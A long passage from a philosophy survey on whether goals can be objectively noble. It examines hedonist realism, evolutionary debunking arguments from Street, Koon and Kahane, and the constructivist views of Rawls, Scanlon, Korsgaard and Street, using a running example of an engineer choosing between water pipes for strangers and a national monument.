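Some naturalists think we are directly acquainted with value whenever something hurts. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *The Feeling of Value* (2016) that badness is part of what pain feels like, and that we get our idea of badness from such experiences. Her account, unlike Boyd's, doesn't require tracing the causes of a word's use over centuries to find out what it refers to.

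Sinhababu reaches a similar view through an argument about knowledge. He accepts that goodness is a natural property, and his objection to Boyd concerns only how moral words get their meaning. In outline, he argues:

1. People disagree so much about morality that many moral beliefs must be false.
2. So the usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable.
3. Introspection, or attending to one's own experience, is reliable.
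4. Introspection shows that pleasure is good and that displeasure is bad.
5. So these are the only basic beliefs about value that we should trust.

Sinhababu uses moral disagreement to rule out the competitors of hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Most people who appeal to disagreement use it against realism. Sinhababu compares noticing that pleasure is good to noticing that one's experience of lemon yellow is bright.

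Step 2 is too sweeping. Disagreement about abortion is little reason to doubt that it is wrong to torture people for fun. Step 4 is more important and more doubtful. A person with a broken leg can tell by introspection that the sensation is awful and that she wants it to stop. An error theorist with a broken leg notices the same things but denies that there is any fact about what she has reason to do. Hedonists reply that being awful in this way just *is* being bad. That may be true, but introspection alone doesn't seem to settle it.

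### Whether the badness of pain depends on attitudes

On Street's definition, realism requires value to be independent of our evaluative attitudes. She accepts that pain is a tempting example for realists, but replies that it presents them with a dilemma. They can either accept or reject a definition of pain as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop.

If realists deny that pain is by definition disliked, they must accept that someone could be in pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg whose drugs make him like the sensation. He still has good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. Realists who say it does also face her Darwinian dilemma, because they must explain why evolution made us dislike exactly those sensations that are bad whether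 or not we dislike them.

Street argues that if realists accept that a sensation counts as pain only because the sufferer has a negative attitude to it, then the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude, and realism about pain is false. She notes that after certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them.

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, replies that her argument conflates several states of mind. Disliking a sensation, or feeling an urge to stop it, is different from believing that it is bad. Animals that have no concepts can be in pain, so pain cannot require the belief. It may well require the dislike, but realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel meant only that pain's badness doesn't depend on anyone's *judgement* about whether it is bad. They never claimed that pain would be bad if nobody disliked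 it. On this definition of realism, a person in pain who judges that his pain isn't bad is mistaken, except perhaps in a few unusual cases.

This reply works, and it clarifies where the two sides still disagree. Both can say pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes it. They differ over a man in agony who concludes, after thorough and coherent reflection, that his pain gives him no reason to take a painkiller. Skarsaune can say the man is wrong, while on the constructivist view Street sketches, he is right about his own reasons. Most people would side with Skarsaune, although they may find it hard to believe anybody could reach such a conclusion without making a mistake.

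### From my pain to anyone's

Even if pain is objectively bad for the person who feels it, the engineer may wonder what the strangers' pain has to do with her. Hedonist realists usually want to show that everyone has a reason to relieve it. The argument can go like this:

1. My pain is bad for me and gives me a reason to stop it.
2. It is bad because of how it feels, and not because it is mine.
3. Other people's pains feel much the same.
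4. So their pains are bad for them.
5. Pain that is bad for someone is also simply bad, and not only bad for that person.
6. Everyone has some reason to prevent what is simply bad.
7. So anyone's pain gives everyone some reason to prevent it.

Critics most often reject step 5, which doesn't follow from the earlier steps. An egoist, who thinks each person has reason to care only about himself, can accept all of those. By analogy, a poison is harmful because of its chemistry, not because of who drinks it, but it harms only the people who drink it. The debate about Street's dilemma doesn't settle this, since Street and Skarsaune are arguing only about whether pain is bad for the sufferer. Skarsaune explicitly treats the claim that pain gives everyone a reason as separate.

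Nagel defended the step in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by arguing that an agonising pain seems no less dreadful when you think about it without considering whose it is. Rawlette similarly holds that the badness we feel in pain is not badness *for* anyone in particular. An opponent can reply that every pain belongs to somebody, and that leaving that person out of the description doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

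A better defence is that the engineer already has a reason to avoid a toothache next year, so a pain can give a reason to someone who isn't currently feeling it. The egoist will say that next year's toothache will at least be *hers*. He then has to explain why this matters so much when the pain would feel just as bad to anyone else. His position is consistent, but many people will find it arbitrary and think step 5 more plausible. The argument also leaves open how strong the reason is, so the engineer might have a much stronger reason to spare her own child pain than to spare a stranger.

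Naturalists who aren't hedonists must also move from personal to impartial value. Railton includes equal concern in his definition of rightness and admits that doing what is right may not be rational for a particular individual. Boyd relies on the claim that meeting one person's needs tends to help meet those of others. This is plausible among neighbours, who can infect or teach one another, but the health of distant strangers may make almost no difference to the engineer's own society.

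### Pipes, monuments and empty wilderness

All these views support the goal of providing clean water. Cholera kills mainly by dehydration, so the strangers' objective interest in clean water is even plainer than Lonnie's. Health also makes most of the other goods in Boyd's cluster easier to obtain. A hedonist would value the pipes because they prevent cramps, fear and grief. Foot could say that an engineer who helps people in need shows the virtue of charity. However, the needs of the species explain kindness within a community more easily than kindness to people far away.

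The monument has value only to the extent that it is good for someone. It might give people pleasure, satisfy a need for beauty or draw citizens together in a common effort. If its backers would still want the honour if they knew everything, including what else the money could have done, Railton would have to count the honour as good for them. The honour's value would then depend on how it compared with the interests of the strangers, some of whom would die without the pipes. A naturalist could favour the monument if it delighted millions for centuries and the pipes served one hamlet. But if every citizen died and no one else ever took an interest in the monument, its continued existence would be worth nothing.

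Some noble goals have even less support. Hedonists value truth only when it improves somebody's experience, so they have to say that a pleasant delusion can be better than an unpleasant discovery. Boyd can give truth more weight because he thinks people need intellectual life. But hedonists can easily explain why the suffering of chickens matters in itself, while Boyd would have to extend his list, which contains only human goods.

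None of these views easily explains why anyone should protect a wilderness that contains no sentient life and that nobody will ever visit. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he could before he died. If only plants are left, he harms nobody's interests and causes no pain, but many people feel that he does something wrong.

Foot can say that an oak in the forest has a good of its own, but this does not by itself give the last man a reason to spare it. She might add that destroying it pointlessly reveals a bad character. A hedonist will probably say that we are imagining how beautiful the forest looks and forgetting that no one will be there to see it. In 1903 Moore tried to guard against this by asking his readers to compare a beautiful world with an ugly one, assuming nobody could ever see either. He still thought it better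 that the beautiful one exist. Anyone who agrees must either add something to the naturalist's list of goods or conclude that value does not always depend on what is good for somebody.

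## Whether evolution undermines belief in objective goals

Every realist has to start from some convictions about value. Moore relied on his readers' sense that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one, and hedonists rely on the conviction that pain is bad. In the best-known evolutionary debunking argument, Street argues that natural selection explains why people hold many of these convictions, and that realists cannot explain how convictions with this origin came to be true. Her argument avoids the genetic fallacy because it depends on whether selection had anything to do with the truth, not just on the fact that our values have causes.

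### What selection favoured

An animal that took danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. Selection should therefore have favoured some ways of valuing over others, and Street thinks human values look much as we would then expect. She lists six common judgements and six opposite ones that people could have made instead.

| What people commonly judge | What they could have judged |
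|---|---|
| If something would help me survive, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| We owe more help to our own children than to strangers | We owe more help to strangers |
| If someone treats me well, I have reason to treat them well | I have reason to harm them |
| Altruists deserve admiration and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment |
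| If someone harms me on purpose, I have reason to shun or punish them | I have reason to seek them out and reward them |

The first judgement is easy to explain. Biologists explain concern for relatives by kin selection, in which genes that make an animal help its relatives can spread because relatives often carry copies of them. Street explains the last three judgements by reciprocal altruism, in which animals gain over time by helping those who help them. The fifth judgement matters most for noble goals, since people call a goal noble partly because they admire anyone who pursues it for the sake of others.

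On Street's account, our ancestors inherited a basic tendency to feel that certain situations call for certain responses, not specific beliefs such as the belief that favours deserve repayment. Chimpanzees seem to share this tendency. Culture and reflection shape such tendencies, and people sometimes decide to resist them. But if we had evolved like social insects, and cared about our own survival only when it served the colony, our considered moral views would presumably be very different too. Street admits that the details are speculative, and offers her argument to anyone who accepts the outline.

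### Coincidence or bad science

Realists have to say whether the pressures of selection were related to the truth about what is valuable. If they were unrelated, Street argues, relying on evolution to lead us to true values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. People could have valued an enormous range of things, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if the values that helped our ancestors reproduce were also the true ones.

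A realist might answer that people can use reason to correct evolution's influence on their values. Street replies that people who reason about values always judge some of their values by others. If selection distorted all their values, they are checking distorted judgements against other distorted judgements. Astronomers can correct a faulty theory with a new observation, but it is unclear what could correct ethical judgements if every intuition is suspect.

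Realists can say instead that selection favoured people who grasped the truth. Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons, as cheetahs evolved to be fast. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival. On the rival hypothesis, a value judgement links a situation to a response that helped our ancestors reproduce, a bit like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the thought was true.

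The rival hypothesis is simpler because it doesn't mention evaluative truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal survive because fires and predators can kill it, but non-natural facts can't harm an animal, so it is unclear how noticing them would help. The rival hypothesis also explains more. People tend to believe that outsiders matter less than members of their own group, and many now think this belief is false. Selection could easily have favoured the belief, but if it is false, selection can't have favoured it for being true. Enoch concedes that irreducible evaluative truths explain nothing, so non-naturalists of his kind have little reason to defend Parfit's hypothesis.

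Naturalists seem better placed. If goodness consists partly in health, then an animal that noticed what kept it healthy was noticing something good, and it is obvious how this helped. Street replies that naturalists have only moved the problem. To find out whether goodness consists in health or in, say, national glory, they consult the moral judgements they are surest of, and selection influenced those as well. It is even harder to see how our ancestors would have gained from knowing what goodness consists in. (She does not aim this at naturalists who let the answer depend on our attitudes, as she thinks Railton does in his account of a person's good.)

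### If survival or pleasure is good

Street assumes that selection could have led us to evaluative truths only by making us able to detect them. Enoch and Skarsaune disagree. Skarsaune's version goes roughly like this:

1. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more descendants.
2. So selection made people enjoy things that helped them reproduce.
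3. People tend to judge that what they enjoy is good.
4. Pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it.
5. So when selection influenced our judgements by way of pleasure, it usually pushed them towards the truth.

In what philosophers call third-factor replies, a third thing, such as pleasure or survival, explains both why we hold a belief and why the belief is true. If pleasure is good, selection made some things good by making them pleasant, so nobody had to detect an evaluative truth. Enoch's version assumes instead that survival is good.

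Skarsaune does not try to prove step 4. If it is false, he says, most of our evaluative beliefs are probably false, but that would be true even if nobody had heard of Darwin. He also accepts that selection may have misled us in ways that do not involve pleasure or pain, though he thinks these influences are weaker. For example, Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, and Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism. His reply gives noble goals only limited support, because it defends the belief that a meal is good for the person who eats it better than it defends our admiration for someone who goes hungry so that a stranger can eat.

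The obvious objection is that the reply assumes what is in question. The engineer learned to admire monuments from schoolbooks that monument builders had paid for. She could reason that monuments are good, and that the books therefore led her to the truth. Nobody would accept this argument, but it has the same form as step 4 and what follows.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, reports the usual answer that every defence of a basic way of forming beliefs is circular in this way. Biologists can explain why eyesight is reliable, but they learned about eyes and predators partly by looking. If we cannot assume anything about value when defending our evaluative beliefs, perhaps we cannot assume anything about the physical world when defending our senses, and then we know nothing. This answer is serious, but it would also help the engineer with her schoolbooks, unless realists can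 say why her case is different.

The most basic principles raise another difficulty. Survival may explain both why we value healthy lungs and why they are good. But if the goodness of survival is a basic truth, as many non-naturalists would say, nothing further explains both that truth and our belief in it. So if a belief needs such an explanation to stay justified, realists are no longer justified in believing that survival is good, or in holding the beliefs they used that principle to defend. They can deny that beliefs need such explanations, perhaps by pointing out that the basic principles of mathematics may lack them too.

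### Evidence about our own reliability

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, tries to say exactly why the schoolbook kind of reasoning is illegitimate. He relies on *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well a person can judge a question and not about the question itself. Simplified, his argument is:

1. The human moral sense probably evolved mainly to promote cooperation and not to produce true moral beliefs.
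2. If realism is true, this is evidence that the moral sense is unreliable, unless some other faculty that is not under similar suspicion can confirm what it tells us.
3. No other faculty can.
4. If the independent evidence suggests on balance that a faculty is unreliable, the beliefs it produces are not justified.
5. So if realism is true, our moral beliefs are not justified.

The word "independent" in step 4 blocks third-factor replies. Koon imagines that a colleague tells Alex she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. Alex later sees three geese in a field. It would be a mistake for him to reason that he sees geese, that hallucinating people only imagine them, and that he is therefore not hallucinating. He has to set aside what he sees and ask how reliable he is likely to be. Koon says realists who appeal to the goodness of survival make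 the same mistake.

Step 4 doesn't require anyone to prove that a faculty is reliable before using it, so it doesn't undermine trust in the senses. We have no independent evidence that eyesight is unreliable, and biologists think it evolved to give animals accurate information about their surroundings. Step 2 relies on the observation that things are rarely good at tasks they did not evolve to do. A heart pumps blood well but cannot do arithmetic. Reading is one exception, since people do it well even though it is too recent for selection to have favoured it. But people can check their reading by asking someone else what a note says, and Koon thinks no comparable check exists for morality.

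The philosopher Katia Vavova objects that we cannot tell whether our evolved beliefs miss the moral truth unless we already know something about that truth. Koon answers with the case of Pete, who has never heard of "morphic resonance fields". A physicist gives him a clicking box and says it detects them. When Pete learns that the box is a defective metronome, he should stop trusting it, even though he still has no idea what such fields would be like. This seems right. Realists can reply that Pete's only reason to trust the box was the physicist's word, whereas the wrongness of torturing a child seems obvious when we think about it.

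Koon's best example is meant to weaken that reply. He imagines aliens who find it obvious that nobody may enter certain forests. They have theories about this duty, and their philosophers argue over its details. Then visiting scientists discover that the forests once lay over radioactive thorium, which damaged the aliens' sperm and eggs, so selection favoured those who stayed away. The thorium has long since decayed into lead. It is hard to believe that the aliens would still be justified in believing in the duty, however obvious it feels.

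The engineer might say that her case is different because she can point to dying children, while the aliens can only repeat that the forests are forbidden. A debunker will answer that selection also explains why she takes a child's death as a reason to act. So she can explain more than the aliens can, but her explanation would not satisfy someone who had set aside all her evolved values.

Koon admits that the demand for independence is his least secure premise. The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks a person should weigh all her evidence together, including the evidence that the suspect faculty provides. On Kelly's view, she might still be justified in believing that torture is wrong after hearing about evolution, although she should often be less confident in her moral beliefs. Whether Koon's argument works therefore depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute about evidence in general.

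Some critics say the argument would also refute itself, because a principle about when beliefs are justified is a principle about what people ought to believe, and selection presumably influenced our sense of that too. Koon (2024) replies in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* that this objection implausibly implies that our moral beliefs would stay justified even if we had evidence that something had impaired our whole capacity to reason about norms. He adds that debunkers needn't be realists about principles of evidence. The second point answers the charge of inconsistency, but it may not satisfy people who think the evidence for evolution gives *everyone* a reason to accept the theory.

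The empirical premise is also disputed. Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon accept that selection shaped some parts of moral thinking, such as certain emotions, but doubt that specifically moral thought is an adaptation. Koon says the debunking argument requires only that two ideas evolved because they promoted cooperation: that other people's lives matter, and that we should sometimes act against our own interests. Little of morality would be left if those two ideas were undermined.

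### Partial and impartial goals

Evolution may cast more doubt on some goals than on others. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick found two principles equally reasonable. One is that each person should pursue his own greatest good. The other, universal benevolence, is that one person's good is no more important than anyone else's. Hauskeller (2015) explains that when the two conflict, we cannot determine by reason what we ought to do.

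De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that evolution can break the tie. Selection would favour people who looked after themselves and their families, but it is hard to see how it could have favoured equal concern for everyone. They attribute belief in universal benevolence to reason instead. Reasoning helped our ancestors survive, and it also let them grasp truths that were of no use for survival. If this is right, the engineer's concern for strangers is better grounded than the patriotism behind the monument. Their account also fits Curry and colleagues' finding that the values nearly all societies share mostly benefit people who already have some connection to one another.

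But a belief can owe a lot to selection without being useful itself. Sympathy and a dislike of arbitrary treatment probably helped people get along in small bands. Anyone who applies them consistently will find it hard to say why a stranger's child should count for less. Impartial concern would then be a by-product of tendencies that selection favoured for other reasons. In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, McKay (2023) argues along these lines that moral reflection is not independent of our evolved responses.

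Street had already considered the suggestion that we grasp evaluative truths with an ability that evolved for something else, as we do in astrophysics. She thinks such a specialised ability is as unlikely to have arisen by accident as the human eye. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that ethics needs only general reasoning, not a specialised ability. That is a fair answer, but general reasoning needs something to start from, and astrophysicists also have observations from telescopes. Aubé Beaudoin (2015), in *La réponse naturelle*, objects that on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view it is still luck that so many adaptive judgements are also true.

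Culture may also explain impartial concern. Societies that taught people to care about more than their own clan might have traded more widely or won more converts, whether or not the teaching was true. Cofnas (2020), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, offers a "how-possibly" explanation of belief in universal benevolence, an account of how the belief could have arisen without being true. Such an account weakens the claim that only reason could have produced the belief, but it doesn't show that reason played no part. Street thinks her dilemma arises for any good scientific explanation of our values that leaves out evaluative truth, so replacing a genetic explanation with a cultural one would not help realists much.

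Another version of the debunking argument would apply to any goal, whatever its content. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* describes the philosopher Richard Joyce's proposal that selection gave people the capacity to think of acts as absolutely required or forbidden. On his account, the capacity made people more cooperative, even if many of the beliefs they formed with it were useless. Belief in universal benevolence would then come from the same suspect source as belief in family duty.

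Egoists can defend themselves too. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that selection should have favoured a mixture of self-interest and care for relatives, so pure egoism, which gives relatives no weight, is about as hard to explain by selection as pure impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite thinkers from many religious and ethical traditions who endorsed something like universal benevolence. Crisp replies that the teachings of these traditions were mostly far from the utilitarian principle and generally allowed some self-love.

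Crisp nevertheless now finds egoism more doubtful than utilitarianism. He imagines visiting two planets, one where rational beings let good things go to waste for no reason and another where they are entirely unselfish. The beings on the first planet seem less rational to him. Many people would probably agree, but an egoist might find both groups strange.

Kahane raises a deeper problem, which is that universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. For that we need other beliefs, such as that pain is bad. This belief is among the easiest to explain by evolution, since creatures that were averse to pain avoided injury and left more descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit our partiality to our own children, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. The engineer would then know that the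 strangers' good counts as much as her own, but would have no reason to think that cholera is bad for them.

The theories of wellbeing most likely to survive evolutionary debunking would be odd, such as the view that the good life consists in ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could defend the belief that pain is bad by appealing to reason or with a third-factor reply. But a parent could use the same defences for her belief that she owes more to her own child. Kahane concludes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot debunk partial goals while keeping their own.

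Hedonists who think we are directly acquainted with the badness of pain may be able to answer the evolutionary argument, because nobody claims quite that kind of acquaintance with the special importance of her own country. Kahane replies that we may learn from introspection what pain is like without learning that it is *bad*. Sinhababu's argument faced the same doubt.

### Scepticism or anti-realism

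Even a successful debunking argument would not show that any goal is worthless. Kahane stresses that it can remove our justification for an evaluative belief but cannot show that the belief is false. The boat may have reached Bermuda by luck. Realists who accept the argument must become sceptics and concede that, although the pipes may be objectively better than the monument, nobody has good grounds to think so.

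Street wants us to reject realism instead. She argues that if realism were true, none of our beliefs about value would be justified. But some surely are, such as the belief that suffering is bad, so realism is false. Anti-realists have no coincidence to explain, because they think evaluative truth depends on our attitudes, including those we owe to selection. A realist can reverse the argument by saying she is surer that torturing children is objectively wrong than of any premise in the debunking argument. Koon replies that Alex may be just as sure about his geese. The realist's confidence doesn't help her if the demand for independence is correct, but it might if Kelly is right.

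Some utilitarians would lose something by giving up realism. Kahane thinks they may have to choose between keeping an objective principle of impartiality without the badness of pain, and keeping the badness of pain without strict impartiality. He thinks many people would find the second far more attractive. Without realism, the engineer could no longer claim that reason itself requires her to count strangers equally, but she would still have reasons to help them if she cares about them. If she learns that she cares less about distant children only because helping them did nothing for her ancestors' genes, she may still decide by her own standards that this is a poor reason to let them die.

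Some philosophers who accept the argument think people should keep their moral beliefs anyway. The dissertation that The Humanist summarises argues that pretending to believe in morality would not motivate people the way real belief does. It adds that keeping moral beliefs is safer, because keeping them if realism is false leaves us with some useful false beliefs, while abandoning them if realism is true may lead us to do serious wrong. This second argument is incomplete, because if selection had nothing to do with moral truth, our present beliefs might also lead us to do serious wrong.

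Koon suggests that morality may be an illusion that helped our ancestors cooperate. That goes beyond his argument, which concludes only that our moral beliefs are unjustified if realism is true. Inferring from evolution that nothing is worth doing also goes too far, because that is itself a claim about value. Someone who has no grounds for thinking the pipes worth building also has no grounds for thinking them worthless.

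## Goals constructed by reason or agreement

Even if value depends on our attitudes, as Street thinks, constructivists deny that the engineer could make the monument the better goal by changing her mind. They argue that people can be wrong about what follows from a procedure of reasoning, choice or agreement, just as chess players can be wrong about whether White can force checkmate.

Some procedures only help people find out what was already true. A fair trial can convict an innocent man, because the trial doesn't determine whether he committed the crime. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) recalls the philosopher John Rawls's example of a procedure that does determine the right result: if people make a series of fair bets, the way the money ends up is fair, whatever it is. There is no separate fact about who should have won. A gambler can still be wrong about how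 much she won, and wishing for more doesn't change the amount.

Christine Korsgaard, a leading constructivist, holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). Ordinary realists instead think a procedure is correct because it leads to answers that are true independently of it.

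For constructivists, which goals are noble depends on which procedure is the right one, and the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau argues that this leaves them with a dilemma. If nothing constrains the reasoning, its results are arbitrary, but if moral standards constrain it, then there are moral standards that nobody constructed, as realists hold.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society's main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own sex, race, class, talents or religion, so they can't rig the principles in their own favour. They know general facts about how societies work, and they want things that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberty and income. Rawls thought they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow inequalities only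 if the better positions were open to all and the arrangement benefited the worst off.

A whole society can be wrong by this standard. Harman had trouble with a society whose moral agreement contains nothing that counts against slavery. Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody would accept an institution under which they might turn out to be a slave, so slavery is unjust in that society even if everyone, including the slaves, approves of it.

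The procedure may not always produce a single answer. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would choose whatever maximized average wellbeing, since each had an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst outcome instead. Unless the set-up determines how cautious the choosers should be, neither man made a mistake, and there is no single answer to what people would choose.

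Suppose the rich society uses the veil to decide how to spend its surplus. Whether it chooses pipes or a monument may depend on who goes behind the veil, and the people behind it don't decide that. If the strangers are included, a chooser who might turn out to be one of them would hardly risk dying of cholera for another country's honour. But an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that Rawls had in mind an agreement between citizens of one society. His choosers would know they were citizens of the rich country, and they might do little for the strangers. Some of his followers wanted to put all of humanity behind the veil. Rawls refused, and proposed only a limited duty to help very poor or disordered societies until they could run decent institutions themselves.

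The monument might not get public money either. Rawls thought the choosers would not let the state tax people to promote excellence for its own sake, since any of them might not care about that kind of excellence. The monument's backers could still pay for it themselves. The veil is of little use to the engineer in choosing a career, because Rawls designed it for institutions.

### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

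T. M. Scanlon's procedure also applies to individuals, and it has no veil of ignorance. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He imagines that the people judging the principles are well informed, are under no pressure and want to reach an agreement. A proposed principle fails if one person's objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to the alternatives.

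If a principle lets rich people ignore strangers they could save at little cost, the strangers can object that they will die. The rich can object to a stricter principle only that it would leave them with slightly less, which is a weaker objection. A society that could easily afford the pipes therefore acts wrongly if it builds a monument instead and lets the strangers die. The engineer's case is harder, because devoting her whole career to strangers is a large sacrifice, and she might reasonably reject a principle that required it. If so, the water project would be a noble goal but not a duty.

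Scanlon also does not let many small benefits outweigh one person's agony. In his example, an accident has trapped Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as strong as Jones's. A hedonist could favour a monument that delighted millions for centuries over pipes that served one hamlet, but Scanlon would probably favour the pipes.

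Critics usually object that both procedures contain moral assumptions from the start. Suppose a nationalist rejects every principle that puts strangers' lives before his country's glory. If "reasonable" means only that he reasons well from his own aims, his rejection is reasonable, and hardly any principle will survive. If it means giving other people's claims their due, his rejection is unreasonable, but then we must know what the strangers are due before we can apply the test. The philosopher Joseph Raz makes a general objection of this kind. Rawls's veil has the same problem. It hides race, sex and class because Rawls took these to be irrelevant to what people deserve, but an aristocrat would say that they are relevant.

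Rawls largely accepted this. He was addressing citizens who already believed in freedom and equality but disagreed about religion and much else, and he wanted to show them what their shared beliefs committed them to. Scanlon also denies that all reasons are constructed. He thinks we must rely on judgements about reasons to decide which objections are strong. Their procedures can still lead to conclusions, such as the one about Jones, that are not obvious from the idea of giving people their due alone. But neither procedure gives the nationalist a reason to care about the strangers if he had none before.

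### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

Korsgaard tries to start from something the nationalist can't reject. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. She thinks they find reasons in their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves. In one example, Camille values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and each of these gives her obligations. Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is roughly this:

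1. When I act for a reason, I treat my goal as worth pursuing.
2. My goals are not valuable independently of anyone's choice. They have value because I endorse them on reflection.
3. I endorse them in the light of identities such as engineer or citizen, which bind me only because I endorse them too.
4. I need such identities because I am a reflective being who can't act without reasons. Korsgaard calls this capacity my humanity.
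5. So if I value anything, I must value my own humanity as the source of its value.
6. Reasons are by nature shareable, so if my humanity gives me reasons, yours gives me reasons as well.
7. So if I value anything, I must value everyone's humanity.

Korsgaard's conclusion applies to every agent. She thinks even a Mafioso has reason to spare his victims, because he values loyalty to his family, and this commits him to valuing his victims' humanity, whether or not he ever notices. Harman, by contrast, thought that his contented employee of Murder, Incorporated had no reason to spare the bank manager.

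If she is right, the nationalist cannot treat the strangers' lives as worthless without undermining the value of his own cause. Respect for humanity most clearly rules out deceiving and coercing people, so the monument's backers may not force anyone to haul stone for it. Kantians also recognise a duty to help others, but it leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much, so not everyone must build pipes. The engineer might be free to design monuments for a living, provided she doesn't act as if strangers didn't matter.

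A realist will reject step 2. If agony is bad in itself, nobody has to endorse avoiding it to make it worth avoiding.

Step 5 is doubtful even if step 2 is true. A cholera vaccine would be useless if there were no cholera, but that doesn't make cholera valuable. Korsgaard would say that humanity is the source of value and not just a condition of it. But a source doesn't need to have what it gives, just as a queen can make someone a knight without being one herself.

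An egoist will stop at step 6 and say that each person's humanity gives reasons only to that person. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private to one person. But chess players understand why their opponents want to win, and this understanding gives them no reason to help. Hedonists had similar trouble showing that pain is simply bad, and not just bad for the person who feels it.

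### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard also defends her conclusion by appealing to what an agent is. Sheltering people is part of what a house is, so we can call a house that lets in the rain a bad one without appealing to an outside standard. She thinks making things happen through one's own choices is likewise part of what an agent is, and that agents can do this only by following principles that any rational agent could adopt. On her view, someone who asks why they should follow such principles is already trying to, if they are acting at all. Philosophers call this strategy constitutivism, because it derives the standards for action from what constitutes action.

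Enoch replied in 2006 that a person could be content to be a "shmagent" instead of an agent. A shmagent is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever aim Korsgaard thinks agents must have. Similarly, someone who doesn't care about checkmate may not really be playing chess, but this gives nobody a reason to play chess instead of some similar game.

Constitutivists answer that agency differs from chess because nobody can opt out of it. Even someone who asks whether to be an agent is deliberating, and so is acting as one. Enoch responds that being unable to stop an activity is not a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day knows what counts as winning but may have no reason to want to win.

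Not every constitutivist relies on the claim that agency is inescapable. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides are mistaken about where the standards of agency get their authority, and that the shmagency objection is weaker than it looks. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems right, since pain can give someone a reason to take a painkiller even if she has no reason to be a creature that feels pain.

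But this defence is only as strong as the account of agency behind it. It is hard to imagine someone acting without taking any steps towards her goals, but many people in history have acted without valuing all of humanity. Korsgaard can say that such people act defectively, as a leaky house shelters defectively. Yet a tyrant who plans a conquest for ten years and carries it out seems to be very good at making things happen through his own choices. If being an agent in Korsgaard's sense requires more than this, the tyrant can sincerely ask Enoch's question.

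### What follows from a person's own standpoint

Street agrees with Korsgaard that things are valuable because people value them. But she denies that valuing something commits a person to valuing humanity, or to any other particular moral conclusion. Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that, on Street's view, a fact is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Everything a person values, together with the ordinary facts, determines what she has reason to do, whether or not she realises it. Because a person's reasons depend on her own attitudes, the view is also a form of subjectivism.

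Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. If each comes across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it, even if it looks delicious, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither is mistaken in what it values, because neither has another value to judge it by. People have many values, so they can be mistaken in holding one that conflicts with the rest.

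The procedure needs rules, and Street cannot include a rule such as "count only kind values", because that would be a moral truth nobody had constructed. She says the rules are just part of what it is to judge that one has a reason. Suppose Joe says he absolutely must be home by midnight, knows that the last train is the only way to get there, and thinks he has no reason at all to catch it. Street would say that Joe doesn't really judge that he must be home, much as someone without children isn't a parent.

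Street's procedure can give different people different answers. If the engineer found that her admiration for monuments conflicted with nearly everything else she cares about, she would be wrong, by her own standards, to choose the monument. Another engineer who still cared above all about national honour after learning all the facts would be right to choose it.

### Caligula

A well-known consequence of Street's view is that an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants only to maximise other people's suffering, would have most reason to torture them. Other people could still have reasons of their own to stop him. But Caligula seems to be making a mistake about what matters, which Street has to deny.

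Street accepts this but denies that it is alarming. The Caligula of the example has a single aim and no confusion about it, and no one has ever met such a person. The real Roman emperor presumably also wanted friends, safety and admiration, and may have had plenty of reasons to be less cruel.

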